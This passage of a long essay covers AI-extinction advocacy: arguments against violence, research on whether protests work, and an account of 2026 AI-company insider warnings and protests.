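Attacking an executive also would not stop AI. Anyone who agrees with MIRI that even a national ban would fail has little reason to expect such an attack to succeed. The company would replace him, its rivals would keep going, and all of them would hire more guards. Advocates want a rule that binds every developer at once, which only governments can make.

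Yudkowsky would have states bomb a rogue data centre, and critics sometimes reply that he is therefore no pacifist. But he supports bombing only as the last step in enforcing a treaty whose terms everyone knows in advance, and a country could avoid being bombed by keeping the treaty. His essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* rests on the difference between such enforcement and private violence. Even if the airstrikes would be reckless, supporting them does not commit him to supporting private violence, just as supporting the police does not commit someone to supporting vigilantes.

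Violence would also make a treaty less likely, and advocates think a treaty is the only remedy that could work. A senator who might have called for one will hesitate if the idea reminds voters of firebombs. Suppose a treaty has a 10% chance of happening and saving everyone, and an attack has a 1% chance of stopping AI by some other route but cuts the treaty's chance to 8%. The attack then lowers the total chance of survival from 10% to about 8.9% (1% + 99% × 8%).

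The commenter's expected-value argument fails here because the attack in this example makes extinction more likely, so the more someone fears extinction, the more reason they have to avoid the attack. With eight billion lives at risk, the attack results in an expected loss of about 86 million lives.

These numbers are invented, and a desperate person could invent others that supported the opposite conclusion. That is a good argument for a flat rule against violence instead of a calculation in each case. Among people frightened of AI, the one who attacks somebody will tend to be the one whose estimate is most badly wrong, and the attack cannot be undone. PauseAI's American branch has such a rule and trains its volunteers to be nonviolent and to follow the law scrupulously.

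When Waite asked whether more people would risk their bodies or their freedom, Trazzi said that this was the goal, and that protests might become more drastic as people grew more desperate. They were talking about hunger strikes and arrest, which harm the protesters themselves. Harming other people is a different kind of act, and people can refuse to do it however desperate they become.

Some critics say that if advocates are peaceful, they cannot really believe what they say. If one frightened person turns violent, others say that the belief itself is dangerous. The two complaints usually come from different people, so neither group has to be inconsistent. But anyone who makes both has stopped treating behaviour as evidence, because the lack of a firebombing should not lower his opinion of the advocates' sincerity or judgement if a firebombing would not have raised it.

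The hunger strikes came closest to satisfying critics, because they were drastic and hurt nobody except the strikers. Even so, the UnHerd columnist thought the strikers were doing too little, given what they believed.

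## What studies of earlier protests show about turnout and credibility

MIRI claims on its pledge page that large marches can be powerful and that small ones can send the wrong message. Advocates who fast, or who march in a group of thirty, often rely on a different claim, that people more readily believe a speaker who acts on what she says. Social scientists have tested versions of both claims, mostly on causes unrelated to AI.

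In 2025, Michael Dickens reviewed the research on protests for readers worried about AI. He gave most weight to natural experiments, in which chance decides which places get a large protest. In several of those studies, the chance event was rain. He concluded that peaceful protests probably work.

### What rain shows about turnout

Comparing places that had large protests with places that had small ones does not reveal what the protests achieved. A conservative county will hold a bigger rally against taxes than a liberal county and will elect more Republicans, but it would have elected them anyway. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, found a way round this problem. They studied the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held more than 500 rallies on 15 April 2009, the day tax returns are due. Their reasoning goes like this:

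1. Every group rallied on the same date, so no organiser could wait for sunshine.
2. Rain keeps people at home. It cut turnout roughly in half in counties that had at least a tenth of an inch that day.
3. Among counties where April rain is equally likely, luck decides which ones get wet on a given day. The 588 wet counties and 2,170 dry ones had voted much alike in 2006 and 2008.
4. If the dry counties later behaved differently from the wet ones, the larger rallies are the likeliest reason, because a shower in April 2009 has no other obvious way to change votes in November 2010.

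The dry places did behave differently, and for at least a year and a half:

| Outcome | Dry places compared with wet ones |
|---|---|
| Residents active as Tea Party organisers, 2010 | about 13% more |
| Turnout at the next year's Tax Day rallies | about double |
| People who strongly supported the Tea Party, October 2010 | about 6 points higher, where the average was 12% |
| Share of the population voting Republican for the House, 2010 | 1.04 points higher, where the average was 15% |
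| Conservative rating of the local representative's votes, 2010 | 3 to 4 points higher out of 100 |
| Chance that a Democratic representative retired before the election | about 9 points higher |

The higher rating amounts to roughly one extra conservative vote out of the 24 that the American Conservative Union scored that year.

The same figures give an estimate of about a dozen additional Republican votes for each additional marcher. Rain reduced protest turnout by 0.082% of a county's population and Republican votes by 1.04% of it, and dividing the second by the first gives about 12.7. The margin of error runs from roughly 4 to 21, so even at the low end, marchers brought in more than their own votes.

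That division is valid only if rain affected votes solely by keeping people away. Rain may also have made those who came less enthusiastic, and it seems to have kept reporters away, since local newspapers in wet areas ran 20–25% fewer articles about the Tea Party that week. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. If either is right, a dry day still helped the movement, but each extra marcher accounted for fewer than a dozen votes.

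They also repeated the analysis with rain from 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008, which could not have affected a rally in 2009. For Republican votes, 9.1% of those days produced an apparent effect larger, in either direction, than the one from rain on the day of the rally. Researchers usually want less than 5%, so the result on votes is only suggestive. For all the outcomes taken together, the figure was 2.9%, so luck is a poor explanation for the whole pattern.

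Raemon wants a march to inform politicians that concern about extinction is not fringe. Madestam and colleagues doubt that the Tea Party rallies worked by informing politicians. A politician who knows that it rained can allow for the weather when she judges a crowd. Even if she cannot, the advantage of a dry rally should shrink as she learns from polls and letters what her voters want. But the effect on representatives' votes was, if anything, larger in the second year. The rallies more likely worked by changing people in the district. Supporters met at the rallies, founded local groups and talked to their neighbours.

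If that is right, a march on Washington would miss part of the benefit, because the 100,000 people who met there would then fly home to different cities. This supports the LessWrong commenter who wanted local pledges as well as the national one. The 2010 rallies also lend some support to Raemon's worry about tiring people out. Turnout fell almost everywhere, and one Tea Party member in Lynchburg explained that after a big Washington rally in September 2009, more of the same seemed "anticlimactic".

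The Tea Party also had an advantage that advocates lack. People energized by a rally could vote Republican in the next election, and the party welcomed them. Neither major American party has endorsed a treaty against superintelligence, so a person convinced by an AI march has no obvious way to vote for one.

### What politicians notice in a crowd

MIRI mainly wants to reach people who already hold office. In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Wouters and Walgrave tested how politicians react to news of a protest. In the spring of 2015, their team surveyed 269 Belgian politicians, including 12 ministers and six party leaders, and showed each two invented television reports about a march for asylum seekers. About 65% of the politicians they approached took part, a high rate for politicians.

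The marchers in every report demanded a quicker, clearer and more humane asylum procedure, but the researchers varied the features of the march. They took these features from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought that people in power respond to protesters who seem worthy, united, numerous and committed. After each report, the politicians rated from 0 to 10 how much the issue interested them, how far they agreed with the marchers, and how likely they were to act.

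| Feature | Weak version | Strong version | Importance | Agreement | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | about 500, fewer than expected | more than 5,000, more than expected | +0.35 | +0.28 | +0.44 |
| Unity | several demands, including peace in Syria | one demand | +0.28 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Worthiness | broken windows and arrests | calm | no clear effect | +0.38 | no clear effect |
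| Commitment | no further protest planned | second protest in a row, another planned | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

These effects are small compared with the differences between politicians' existing opinions. On importance, the model's predicted score is 9.4 for the kind of politician most sympathetic to asylum seekers and 3.0 for the least sympathetic. A march that was strong on all four features raised average agreement from 5.3 to 6.4, which will not convert an opponent but might persuade someone undecided. Left-wing and right-wing politicians reacted to the marches in much the same way. Wouters and Walgrave expect protests to have more influence on newer issues, where politicians have had less time to settle their views. Extinction from AI is a newer issue than asylum, but nobody in the experiment saw a march about it. The politicians also reported what they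 would do, which may differ from what they actually do.

Besides having more marchers, the large march in the reports had beaten expectations and the film showed packed streets, while the small one had fallen short of expectations and the film showed gaps in the crowd. So the experiment doesn't show whether 5,000 marchers would impress a politician who had heard to expect 50,000. That matters to MIRI because it has set expectations by advertising 100,000. A crowd of 80,000 would be by far the largest ever to march about AI, but reporters could still call it 20,000 short.

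The result on unity suggests a problem for coalitions like the one that marched in London in February. In the experiment, adding a second demand weakened the march, even though that demand was for peace in Syria, which hardly any Belgian politician opposes. Having a single demand helped about as much as a tenfold increase in the crowd. A coalition that only doubles turnout may well lose more by adding demands than it gains in numbers. Stop the AI Race asks for one precise thing, so it is less exposed to this problem.

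Politicians did not respond noticeably to the diversity of the marchers. Diversity may matter more to ordinary citizens. *The Persuasive Power of Protest. How Protest wins Public Support* (Wouters, 2019) links their support for protesters to diversity as well as to Tilly's four features.

### Peaceful, disruptive and violent protest

The best-known evidence on tactics comes from the American civil rights era. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. He also studied the riots that broke out in many cities after Martin Luther King's murder in 1968, using rain much as Madestam and colleagues did. He estimated that violent protests moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans and probably decided that year's election for Richard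 Nixon.

Wasow's explanation is that protesters with little power can still get an issue into the news, but their tactics affect what the news is about. Reporters wrote about rights when protesters stayed peaceful, especially when police or mobs attacked them, and about crime and disorder when protesters started the violence. Southern organisers often marched in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news, and they picked Selma, Alabama, partly because nearby Montgomery had television stations.

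AI advocates can copy the timing but not the contrast between peaceful marchers and brutal police. Police don't set dogs on protesters outside Anthropic, so a peaceful march there gives television editors little to show. Wasow's findings are better evidence that violence would hurt the advocates than that a peaceful march would help them.

Even the finding on violence may depend on when and where the protests happened. In an article by Blei, the political scientist Ryan Enos warns that the riots of the 1960s came near the peak of racial tension in the twentieth century and did far more damage than recent unrest. Enos and two colleagues had found that violent protest in Los Angeles brought out voters who supported more liberal policies on education. That result is a reason for caution about any general rule, but it would be reckless to use it to justify a riot about AI.

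Most of the tactics that advocates argue over fall between a march and a riot. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments on what they call extreme protest, meaning acts that onlookers see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. The participants, 3,399 in total according to Psyciencia, read about movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump, and about tactics such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The more extreme the tactics, the less participants supported the movement. In five of the six experiments, they also cared less about the cause.

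Sympathisers reacted much as everyone else did. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, conservatives lost enthusiasm for anti-abortion activists who blocked a clinic's entrance, and liberals lost enthusiasm for anti-Trump protesters who stopped traffic. Onlookers thought the acts immoral, so they stopped seeing the activists as people like themselves. Activists seem not to expect this. In a pilot survey of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they tended to think such tactics would win the public over.

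In these experiments, every participant hears about the protest, whatever form it takes. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that in real life a radical act gets far more coverage than a moderate one. Suppose a moderate march wins over 3 of every 100 people who hear of it and a blockade wins over 1, but ten times as many people hear of the blockade. For every 100 people the march reaches, it gains 3 supporters and the blockade gains 10. If the blockade instead puts off 1 person in 100, it loses 10 supporters because of the wider coverage, rather than 1. So his objection supports disruptive tactics only if they still win people over on balance, or if even hostile publicity is worth having.

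This research applies most directly to Stop AI's sit-ins at OpenAI's entrance, because they are meant to obstruct people. It applies poorly to the hunger strikes, because the strikers harmed nobody else and blocked no traffic. An onlooker might find a hunger strike foolish or upsetting, but would have little reason to think it violated anybody's rights.

### Whether acting on a belief makes others credit it

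Marching can be a costly signal, and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich studied similar acts, which he called credibility-enhancing displays, in a 2009 paper. For example, someone who says a mushroom is safe gives better evidence by eating it. In Henrich's mathematical model, learners who judge others by their conduct can keep a costly belief alive in a group, and he used the model to explain why religions require fasts and sacrifices. The model shows that judging by conduct could have these effects, but it does not measure how strong that habit is in people today.

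In a 2018 study, Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues examined a campaign in 58 Connecticut towns in which local volunteers encouraged their neighbours to install solar panels. Volunteers who had themselves installed panels through the campaign recruited about 63% more households than those who had not. The keenest volunteers may have been better at recruiting anyway, so this comparison alone does not prove that their own panels made the difference.

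The research closest to the challenge concerns climate scientists. In 2016 Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber published two large online surveys in which people read a climate researcher's advice on flying less, saving energy at home or taking public transport. Some read that the researcher had a small carbon footprint, and others read that it was large. A large footprint made the researcher much less credible and people less willing to follow the advice, whether or not they thought climate change was important. In 2019 the same team found that a large footprint also reduced support for the policies a climate expert recommended. Experts who had since cut their emissions regained much of their credibility, so an advocate who starts marching late may not lose much credibility for having stayed at home.

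The climate researcher, though, does what he tells other people not to do. An advocate who asks governments for a treaty but doesn't march does not contradict herself in that way. The closest parallels are someone who urges others to march but never goes, and someone who warns of extinction while being paid to make AI more powerful. Attari and her colleagues' results are therefore a bigger problem for the insider strategy than for Soares, who mainly asks people to call their representatives.

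It is also easier to show that conduct affects trust than that it changes anyone's mind about a fact. The householders in Connecticut were deciding whether to buy solar panels, so a neighbour who had bought them was a good guide. A hunger strike outside DeepMind doesn't offer the same guidance on whether machines may kill everyone. It can still influence a listener who relies on experts' testimony, but that listener should give more weight to a fast by a leading AI researcher than to one by an activist.

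Politicians may care less about sacrifice than about numbers. Commitment had the weakest results in the Belgian experiment, where its only clear effect was to make politicians somewhat more likely to mention the march to colleagues. But the committed marchers in that experiment only shook their fists and planned another march for the following week, which is a much smaller sacrifice than a hunger strike.

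### Washington in 1963, New York in 1982, London in 2003

Advocates and sceptics who argue about a march on Washington usually have famous demonstrations in mind, and these ended very differently.

| Demonstration | Turnout | Main demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 28 August 1963 | 200,000 (New York Times); about 250,000 (most historians) | a strong civil rights law, and jobs | the Civil Rights Act, July 1964 |
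| New York, 12 June 1982 | 700,000 to a million (press and historians) | a mutual halt to the nuclear arms race | a non-binding vote in the House, 1983; a treaty on one class of missiles, 1987 |
| London, 15 February 2003 | 750,000 (police); up to two million (organisers) | no invasion of Iraq | the invasion, March 2003 |

The 1963 March on Washington, the most favorable example for large marches, did not put civil rights on the agenda. President Kennedy had already asked Congress for a civil rights law in June. In polls Wasow collected, the share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, before the march. The more likely cause was the campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, that spring, when police used dogs and fire hoses on demonstrators, many of them children.

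Historians disagree about how much the march helped to pass the bill. Some think the huge, orderly crowd reassured politicians who had expected a riot, and strengthened the coalition of unions and churches that later lobbied for the bill. Others give more weight to Kennedy's assassination and Lyndon Johnson's skill in getting the bill past a long Senate filibuster. The marchers had much less success with their economic demands. They asked for a national minimum wage of $2 an hour, which Congress did not deliver until 1974, after inflation had reduced its value considerably.

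In a Gallup poll that August, 60% of the people who had heard of the planned march viewed it unfavourably and 23% favourably. The law still passed within a year, which should encourage advocates who stay at home for fear of looking bad.

The crowd in Central Park in 1982 supported the nuclear freeze, a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union should both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each able to check on the other. The freeze is the best precedent for the advocates' demands, because a conditional pause would also require rivals to stop together under inspection. Organisers of a 2026 walkout claim that the rally made Washington and Moscow step back from the arms race.

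The dates do not support such a strong claim. Ronald Reagan had proposed talks on cutting long-range missiles in May 1982, a month before the rally. Relations between the two governments got worse over the next year and a half. The United States began placing new missiles in Western Europe in November 1983, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks on those weapons. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected its own version. Reagan won 49 states in 1984 against an opponent who supported the freeze. The treaty that abolished medium-range missiles came in December 1987, more than five years after the rally and almost three years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow.

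The historian Lawrence Wittner makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend. He argues that the peace movement in Europe and America made it politically damaging for Reagan to refuse to negotiate, and he cites officials who had worried that the freeze campaign would lose them votes in Congress for new weapons. Other historians credit Gorbachev, the weak Soviet economy or Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons. Even if Wittner is right, the movement also spent years on town meetings, state referendums and lobbying, and nobody can separate the effect of the single rally in June from the effect of that work.

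The 2003 London march against the Iraq war was part of a day of protest in hundreds of cities, probably the largest the world had seen, but the protests did not stop the war. The American Congress had authorised it four months earlier, and President Bush said that heeding the protesters would be like making policy by focus group. In Britain, 139 Labour members of parliament rebelled, but the government won the vote in March with Conservative support.

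Turnout alone cannot force a government to drop a plan its leaders are committed to. Some historians think the protests against the Iraq war mattered elsewhere or later. On 1 March 2003, while a large crowd demonstrated in Ankara, the Turkish parliament narrowly failed to approve the passage of American troops, though the war was so unpopular in Turkey that parliament might have voted the same way without the protests. In 2013, memories of Iraq influenced the British parliament when it voted against striking Syria.

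The marchers of 1963 had a bill before Congress and a president who wanted it passed, while those of 2003 had neither. Advocates today are closer to the marchers of 2003, since no treaty on superintelligence is waiting for a vote and a march would have to help create demand for one. The march of 100,000 people that MIRI has in mind would also be smaller, at about 0.03% of the American population compared with about 0.13% in 1963.

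### What is known about small protests

Researchers know least about protests of the size that advocates hold. Leuschner (2024) notes that only a few studies have looked at how politicians react to different types of protest, and that these do not show which protest actions work better than others. Records of small events are also poor. Madestam and colleagues combined three counts of the Tea Party rallies, and in less populous counties it was more common for one of the three to omit a rally.

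Their study is still the most encouraging evidence for a small march. In counties that held a rally, average turnout was only about 815, and rain reduced it by about 230. The later differences in votes and organisers therefore came from crowds not much larger than the London march, which drew three hundred people to King's Cross. But unlike that march, each rally was part of a national event with at least 440,000 people, and anyone who read about the rally in their town would have known there were hundreds of others.

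Some very small protests have worked. Four students sat down at a segregated lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, in February 1960, and within weeks others were doing the same across the South. The sociologists Michael Biggs and Kenneth Andrews later found that Southern cities with sit-ins were more likely to desegregate their lunch counters. Even a few people occupying stools could cost a shop a day's business, while a small protest on the pavement outside OpenAI costs the company nothing.

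MIRI's claim that a small march can send the wrong message remains untested. The Belgian politicians were less impressed by 500 marchers than by 5,000, but the researchers had no comparison group without a march, so 500 marchers may still have been better than none.

In principle, a march should lower an official's estimate of public concern only if it is smaller than she expected. A march of 300 people would raise the estimate of an official who had assumed that nobody worries about extinction from AI, but it might lower the estimate of one who had read that most voters fear AI, or that 100,000 people were coming. Most small marches, though, are more likely to leave officials' estimates unchanged, because many officials would never hear of them. Madestam and colleagues think that newspapers ran fewer articles in areas where it rained because editors do not consider a small rally worth covering.

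A small group may have more influence by meeting politicians than by demonstrating outside. Leuschner notes that policy change becomes more likely when politicians meet protesters, listen to their demands or take up the issue within their own party. Sixty volunteers are easy to overlook outside the Capitol, but each will be heard if they split up and visit sixty representatives' offices. PauseAI's American branch protested outside the Capitol and visited representatives' offices on the same trip.

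An experiment could test MIRI's claim directly and fairly cheaply. Researchers would show each congressional staffer one of four short news reports about a treaty on superintelligence. The reports would be identical except that three would mention a march, of 300, 5,000 or 100,000 people, and the fourth would mention none. The researchers would then ask each staffer how many voters care about the issue and whether their member of Congress should support the treaty. If staff who read about 300 marchers gave lower answers than those who read about no march, that would support MIRI's decision to wait, while higher answers would support the decision to march in London and San Francisco.

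## September to December 2026, when insiders spoke out and wider groups protested

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The thread drew tens of millions of views, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Until then, sceptics had mainly asked writers and campaigners why they had not marched on Washington, but now they could ask the people who build AI.

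### What the employees said

Coxon seems to have expected people to doubt him. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, adding that executives and senior researchers speak more mildly to the press than he heard them speak in private. In his account, many people at OpenAI did not understand what was at stake, while people at Anthropic did but were racing anyway because they thought nobody else would act responsibly.

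Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. (Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* misreported his figure as under 10%.) He said current models are not an extinction threat, but that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. His colleague Samuel Marks, who works on ways for people to supervise advanced AI, also backed Coxon. According to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), Marks stressed that he was not writing on Anthropic's behalf.

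On 10 September Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who had been at OpenAI for five years, wrote that AI "might kill everyone and we need to slow down". Irreplaceable, the group that organised a walkout in October, quotes his post on its page *National Walkout to Freeze AI*.

These statements are good evidence that some senior safety researchers fear extinction, but weaker evidence about everyone else at the companies. Coxon told WIRED that the consensus among his colleagues at Anthropic was that it was "crunch time", but he was reporting private conversations. In July, nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking Washington to slow the pace of AI, by Scripps News' count, though people can want a slower pace without expecting AI to kill anyone.

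The insiders' claim, like MIRI's, was conditional. Coxon told CNN that no existing model could cause extinction, and that he feared a future system able to improve itself faster than people could supervise it. He told The Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

### Why many readers did not believe them

Goedecke wrote his defence of the believers' sincerity in response to Coxon's thread. He wrote that some readers took the thread for a publicity campaign for regulation, while others thought Coxon was promoting himself or trying to raise the share prices of AI companies. Still others thought that anyone who really believed such a thing would do more than post about it.

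He answers by pointing to the long record of writing on the danger, including Yudkowsky's papers from 2008 and "p(doom)", a shorthand for its probability that researchers have used since about 2010. He thinks people with such a record have "earned the right to be treated as sincere".

This is a strong defence of Yudkowsky but a weaker one of Coxon, who was about nine years old in 2008. A young researcher who repeats the belief in 2026 may have absorbed it from colleagues without much thought, so his actions are better evidence than what others wrote years ago.

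The share-price theory fits an executive who talks vaguely about vast power much better than it fits a researcher who resigns. The timing gives it some support, since Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, ten weeks after the thread, and a company might like investors to hear that its product is frighteningly powerful. But Coxon called the company irresponsible, and Hubinger said it had no plan for the most important problem it faces. An investor who believed them would hope for profits but also worry about new laws and disasters.

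In *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, a report for the local news site Mission Local, Pho (2026) points to a warning in Anthropic's IPO paperwork that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. Pho treats the warning as part of the company's sales pitch. A more mundane explanation is that investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk from them, so its lawyers have reason to list every danger they can think of. The warning shows that Anthropic thought the risk worth disclosing, but it doesn't show how frightened anyone there is.

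### Why not quit?

The natural question for AI company employees who fear extinction is why they don't quit, rather than why they don't march. They are adding to the danger by building something they think may kill everyone, whereas a campaigner who stays at home only fails to help.

How hard that question is to answer depends on what she does at work. Coxon helped to make models more capable, so when he left, he stopped contributing directly to what he feared. Hubinger, Marks and Gao work on making AI safer. If Hubinger resigned, Anthropic's next model would be no weaker, but the company might understand it less well. The question is hardest for the researchers who, according to Coxon, build more capable models and share his fear but admit it only in private.

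Safety researchers can't dismiss it completely, though. Their work helps a company release stronger models, and their presence makes the company look careful.

Many believers stay in their jobs because they think careful people had better build superintelligence first, and Goedecke explains their reasoning. An AI powerful enough to end humanity could also save it, and some researchers think people will not survive in the long run without such help. Many also expect a "hard takeoff", in which the first AI able to improve itself gets better so quickly that no rival can catch up. A researcher who accepts all this and thinks she can build a safe system should be working day and night, and quitting would be hard to reconcile with her beliefs.

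He gives the example of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for expecting AI to improve gradually rather than in a sudden leap, who joined OpenAI on the day the essay came out. Christiano said he joined because of "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress would very soon lead to a catastrophic loss of control. Much the same fear had just led Coxon to leave Anthropic. An observer could not have told from these moves alone which of them was more afraid.

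Coxon pointed out a weakness in the argument for staying, which is that employees of any company can tell themselves theirs is the responsible one. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a more responsible company, and the two have raced each other since. At most one company can be the most careful, so if the staff of three companies each believe theirs is, at least two groups are wrong, and all three are speeding up the race.

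An employee who stays because her rivals would go on without her should at least want an agreement that stops everyone. Whether she says so in public is a fairer test of her sincerity than whether she resigns. Gao passed that test when he wrote that "we need to slow down", as did the employees who signed the July letter. An employee who cites the race to justify her job but never asks for it to end has a worse answer.

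These employees may not have given up much by speaking out. Anthropic responded to CNN's questions by pointing to a follow-up post by Hubinger, which suggests that he was not in trouble. Resigning is a greater sacrifice, but even that does not persuade everyone. Some readers accused Coxon of self-promotion after he gave up his job, and critics can always make that accusation because a researcher who resigns publicly does gain an audience.

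### The protests, in order

The first protest after the thread took place on the morning of Thursday 17 September, the last day of a large technology conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). The next day, a group that one hostile writer called "small but vocal" marched outside OpenAI and Anthropic to demand an emergency response to the AI race.

The National Walkout to Freeze AI followed on Tuesday 20 October. Protests took place in more than 50 American cities, according to UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, which relays a report by France 24.

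On Saturday 14 November, Stop the AI Race held its fourth demonstration since March, a few days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado*, based on reporting by the news agency AFP, describes about 150 people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco and simultaneous rallies in about 20 cities, including Montreal and Berlin. In Paris, about 100 people marched, according to an organiser. Clubic's *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* gives the planned route, from the American embassy to the Chinese embassy, then to a square opposite the Eiffel Tower.

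In July the group had asked chief executives for a conditional pause, but now it wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. MIRI wants something very similar, and in May it had published a draft agreement modelled on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer who marched in San Francisco, explained the reason for a treaty by saying that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gets ahead, and if only the United States slows down, China gets ahead.

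There was also a protest in Washington that day, and Soares, MIRI's president, took part. MIRI still plans to wait for 100,000 pledges before holding its own march. La Nación gives no turnout for the Washington protest.

The following Thursday, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, two groups protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. The first wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, or RSI, in which AI systems design and train their successors. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reports that former Anthropic and OpenAI researchers took part. One speaker, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given up a high salary at OpenAI because he worried about where AI was heading. He asked listeners to imagine a swarm of AIs running experiments, sharing the results and training new AIs, and said the companies planned to automate that whole process.

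A ban on RSI is a precise demand, like the conditional pause. But if it covered only research done with no human involvement, a company could easily evade it by having one person approve every AI-generated proposal.

At noon the second group, Stop AI, sat down in front of the doors, and police arrested four people. One was Guido Reichstadter, who had fasted outside Anthropic the year before. He called the protest "the first step in mobilizing the mass collective action". KTVU also interviewed a protester it named as Katja Grace of Berkeley, who said it was dangerous to give AIs more power when nobody can tell what they want. She is presumably the researcher who, in 2022, tentatively suggested slowing AI but did not list a march among the ways to do it.

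On the same day, protesters at the Nasdaq building in New York's Times Square had different concerns. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) describes their fears that pension funds would lose money in an AI bubble, and their anger at the use of AI in surveillance and war. Police arrested at least four people who tried to block the door.

In late November PauseAI's British branch marched through London again. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, published interviews with three marchers, aged 24, 33 and 60, and each brought up human extinction. The 33-year-old admitted that it sounded "very crazy and very science fiction". Three people are a tiny sample, but the speeches at the February march had been mostly about other subjects.

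| Protest | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 14 November | about 150 | AFP, in La Nación |
| Paris, 14 November | about 100 | an organiser, in La Nación |
| San Francisco, 19 November | about three dozen by 11:00 | The Guardian, relayed by UA.News |
| San Francisco, 19 November | more than 100 | Pho |
| New York, 19 November | about 30 | The Guardian, relayed by UA.News |
| London, late November | hundreds | Yeni Şafak |

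The two San Francisco figures for 19 November need not conflict, because more people may have arrived after 11:00.

Turnout in San Francisco, where AI companies are based, did not grow over the year, although public attention to the danger increased enormously. Stop the AI Race drew 150 to 200 people there in March, between 200 and 400 in July, and about 150 in November. By November, tens of millions of people had seen an insider say that AI could kill them. The movement did spread to more places. If the 20 cities that held protests on 14 November averaged 100 people each, 2,000 people took part, but that average is a guess based on published figures from only Paris and San Francisco.

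The Greek site enikos.gr quotes a Berkeley student at the San Francisco rally as saying that people might hear the movement as a whisper, but that many people whispering together make a lot of noise.

### The walkout as a different answer

Irreplaceable chose a date without waiting for 100,000 pledges, and offered to tell each volunteer where the nearest site was instead of asking them to fly to Washington. Someone in Denver who would not buy a plane ticket to protest with forty strangers could join a rally downtown.

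The group also recruited through other organisations. Its page lists 18 partners, including the Women's March, the environmental Sunrise Movement, the union National Nurses United, the consumer group Public Citizen and Stop the AI Race, but not MIRI or PauseAI. Most of the partners were well known for other causes long before they took up AI. They have members who already trust them, and staff who know how to get a permit and draw a crowd. Most people at the San Francisco protest in March came because they knew somebody who was going, so recruiting through these organisations probably works better than a web page with a counter.

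Nobody seems to have published a national turnout figure. If each of 50 sites drew 100 people, 5,000 took part. To match the crowd MIRI wants, the sites would have needed an average of 2,000 people each, compared with about 815 at the Tea Party rallies of 2009.

Irreplaceable used the insiders' warnings to advertise the walkout. Five of the seven quotations on its page come from current or former staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, including both chief executives. Below the quotations, the group says that people who build AI think it could kill everyone, and accuses those people of stealing work, destroying jobs, wrecking the climate and spying on communities. In its slogan, supporters refuse to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives".

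Local reports suggest that the people who came cared mostly about the first three, and none of the reports cited here mentions extinction. At Florida A&M University, WTXL found students worried about surveillance and about software that rejects job applicants before a person has seen them. Denver7 covered a walkout at the Colorado School of Mines, where the organiser talked about cheating, the climate and jobs for programmers. The organiser of the rally in downtown Denver wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres. In Boston the head of the state teachers' union asked for "educators, not ed-tech", according to Boston 25 News (2026).

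Reporters may have missed the marchers who fear extinction. If 5% of the marchers came mainly for that reason, a reporter who interviewed three people at random would have an 86% chance (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) of meeting none of them. Yet 5% of 5,000 marchers would be 250 people, more than the whole crowd in San Francisco in November. So a broad coalition can bring out more people who fear extinction than a narrow march does, while making them much harder to notice.

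It is also hard to tell from the walkout whether people sincerely fear extinction, because some students may have joined over surveillance instead. For someone who doubts that anyone has this fear, 150 people asking for a treaty on superintelligence are better evidence than thousands asking for several things at once.

The larger problem is that the partners could settle for measures that let companies go on trying to build superintelligence. The organisers wanted a freeze until the public has more say over AI, a share in its economic benefits and stronger safety protections. But Congress could satisfy many of the marchers by taxing AI companies, regulating surveillance and allowing local control over data centres. A treaty against superintelligence would not change the cameras and hiring software already in use.

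A broad coalition does less harm when its members want the same policy for different reasons. A law that stopped companies from training larger models would lower the risk of extinction even if most of its supporters were thinking about their jobs. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* takes deepfakes and job losses seriously, though not water use, and its writer could work with the teachers' union on some things. Sloan, who marched in July for a single exact demand, seems less likely to join such a coalition.

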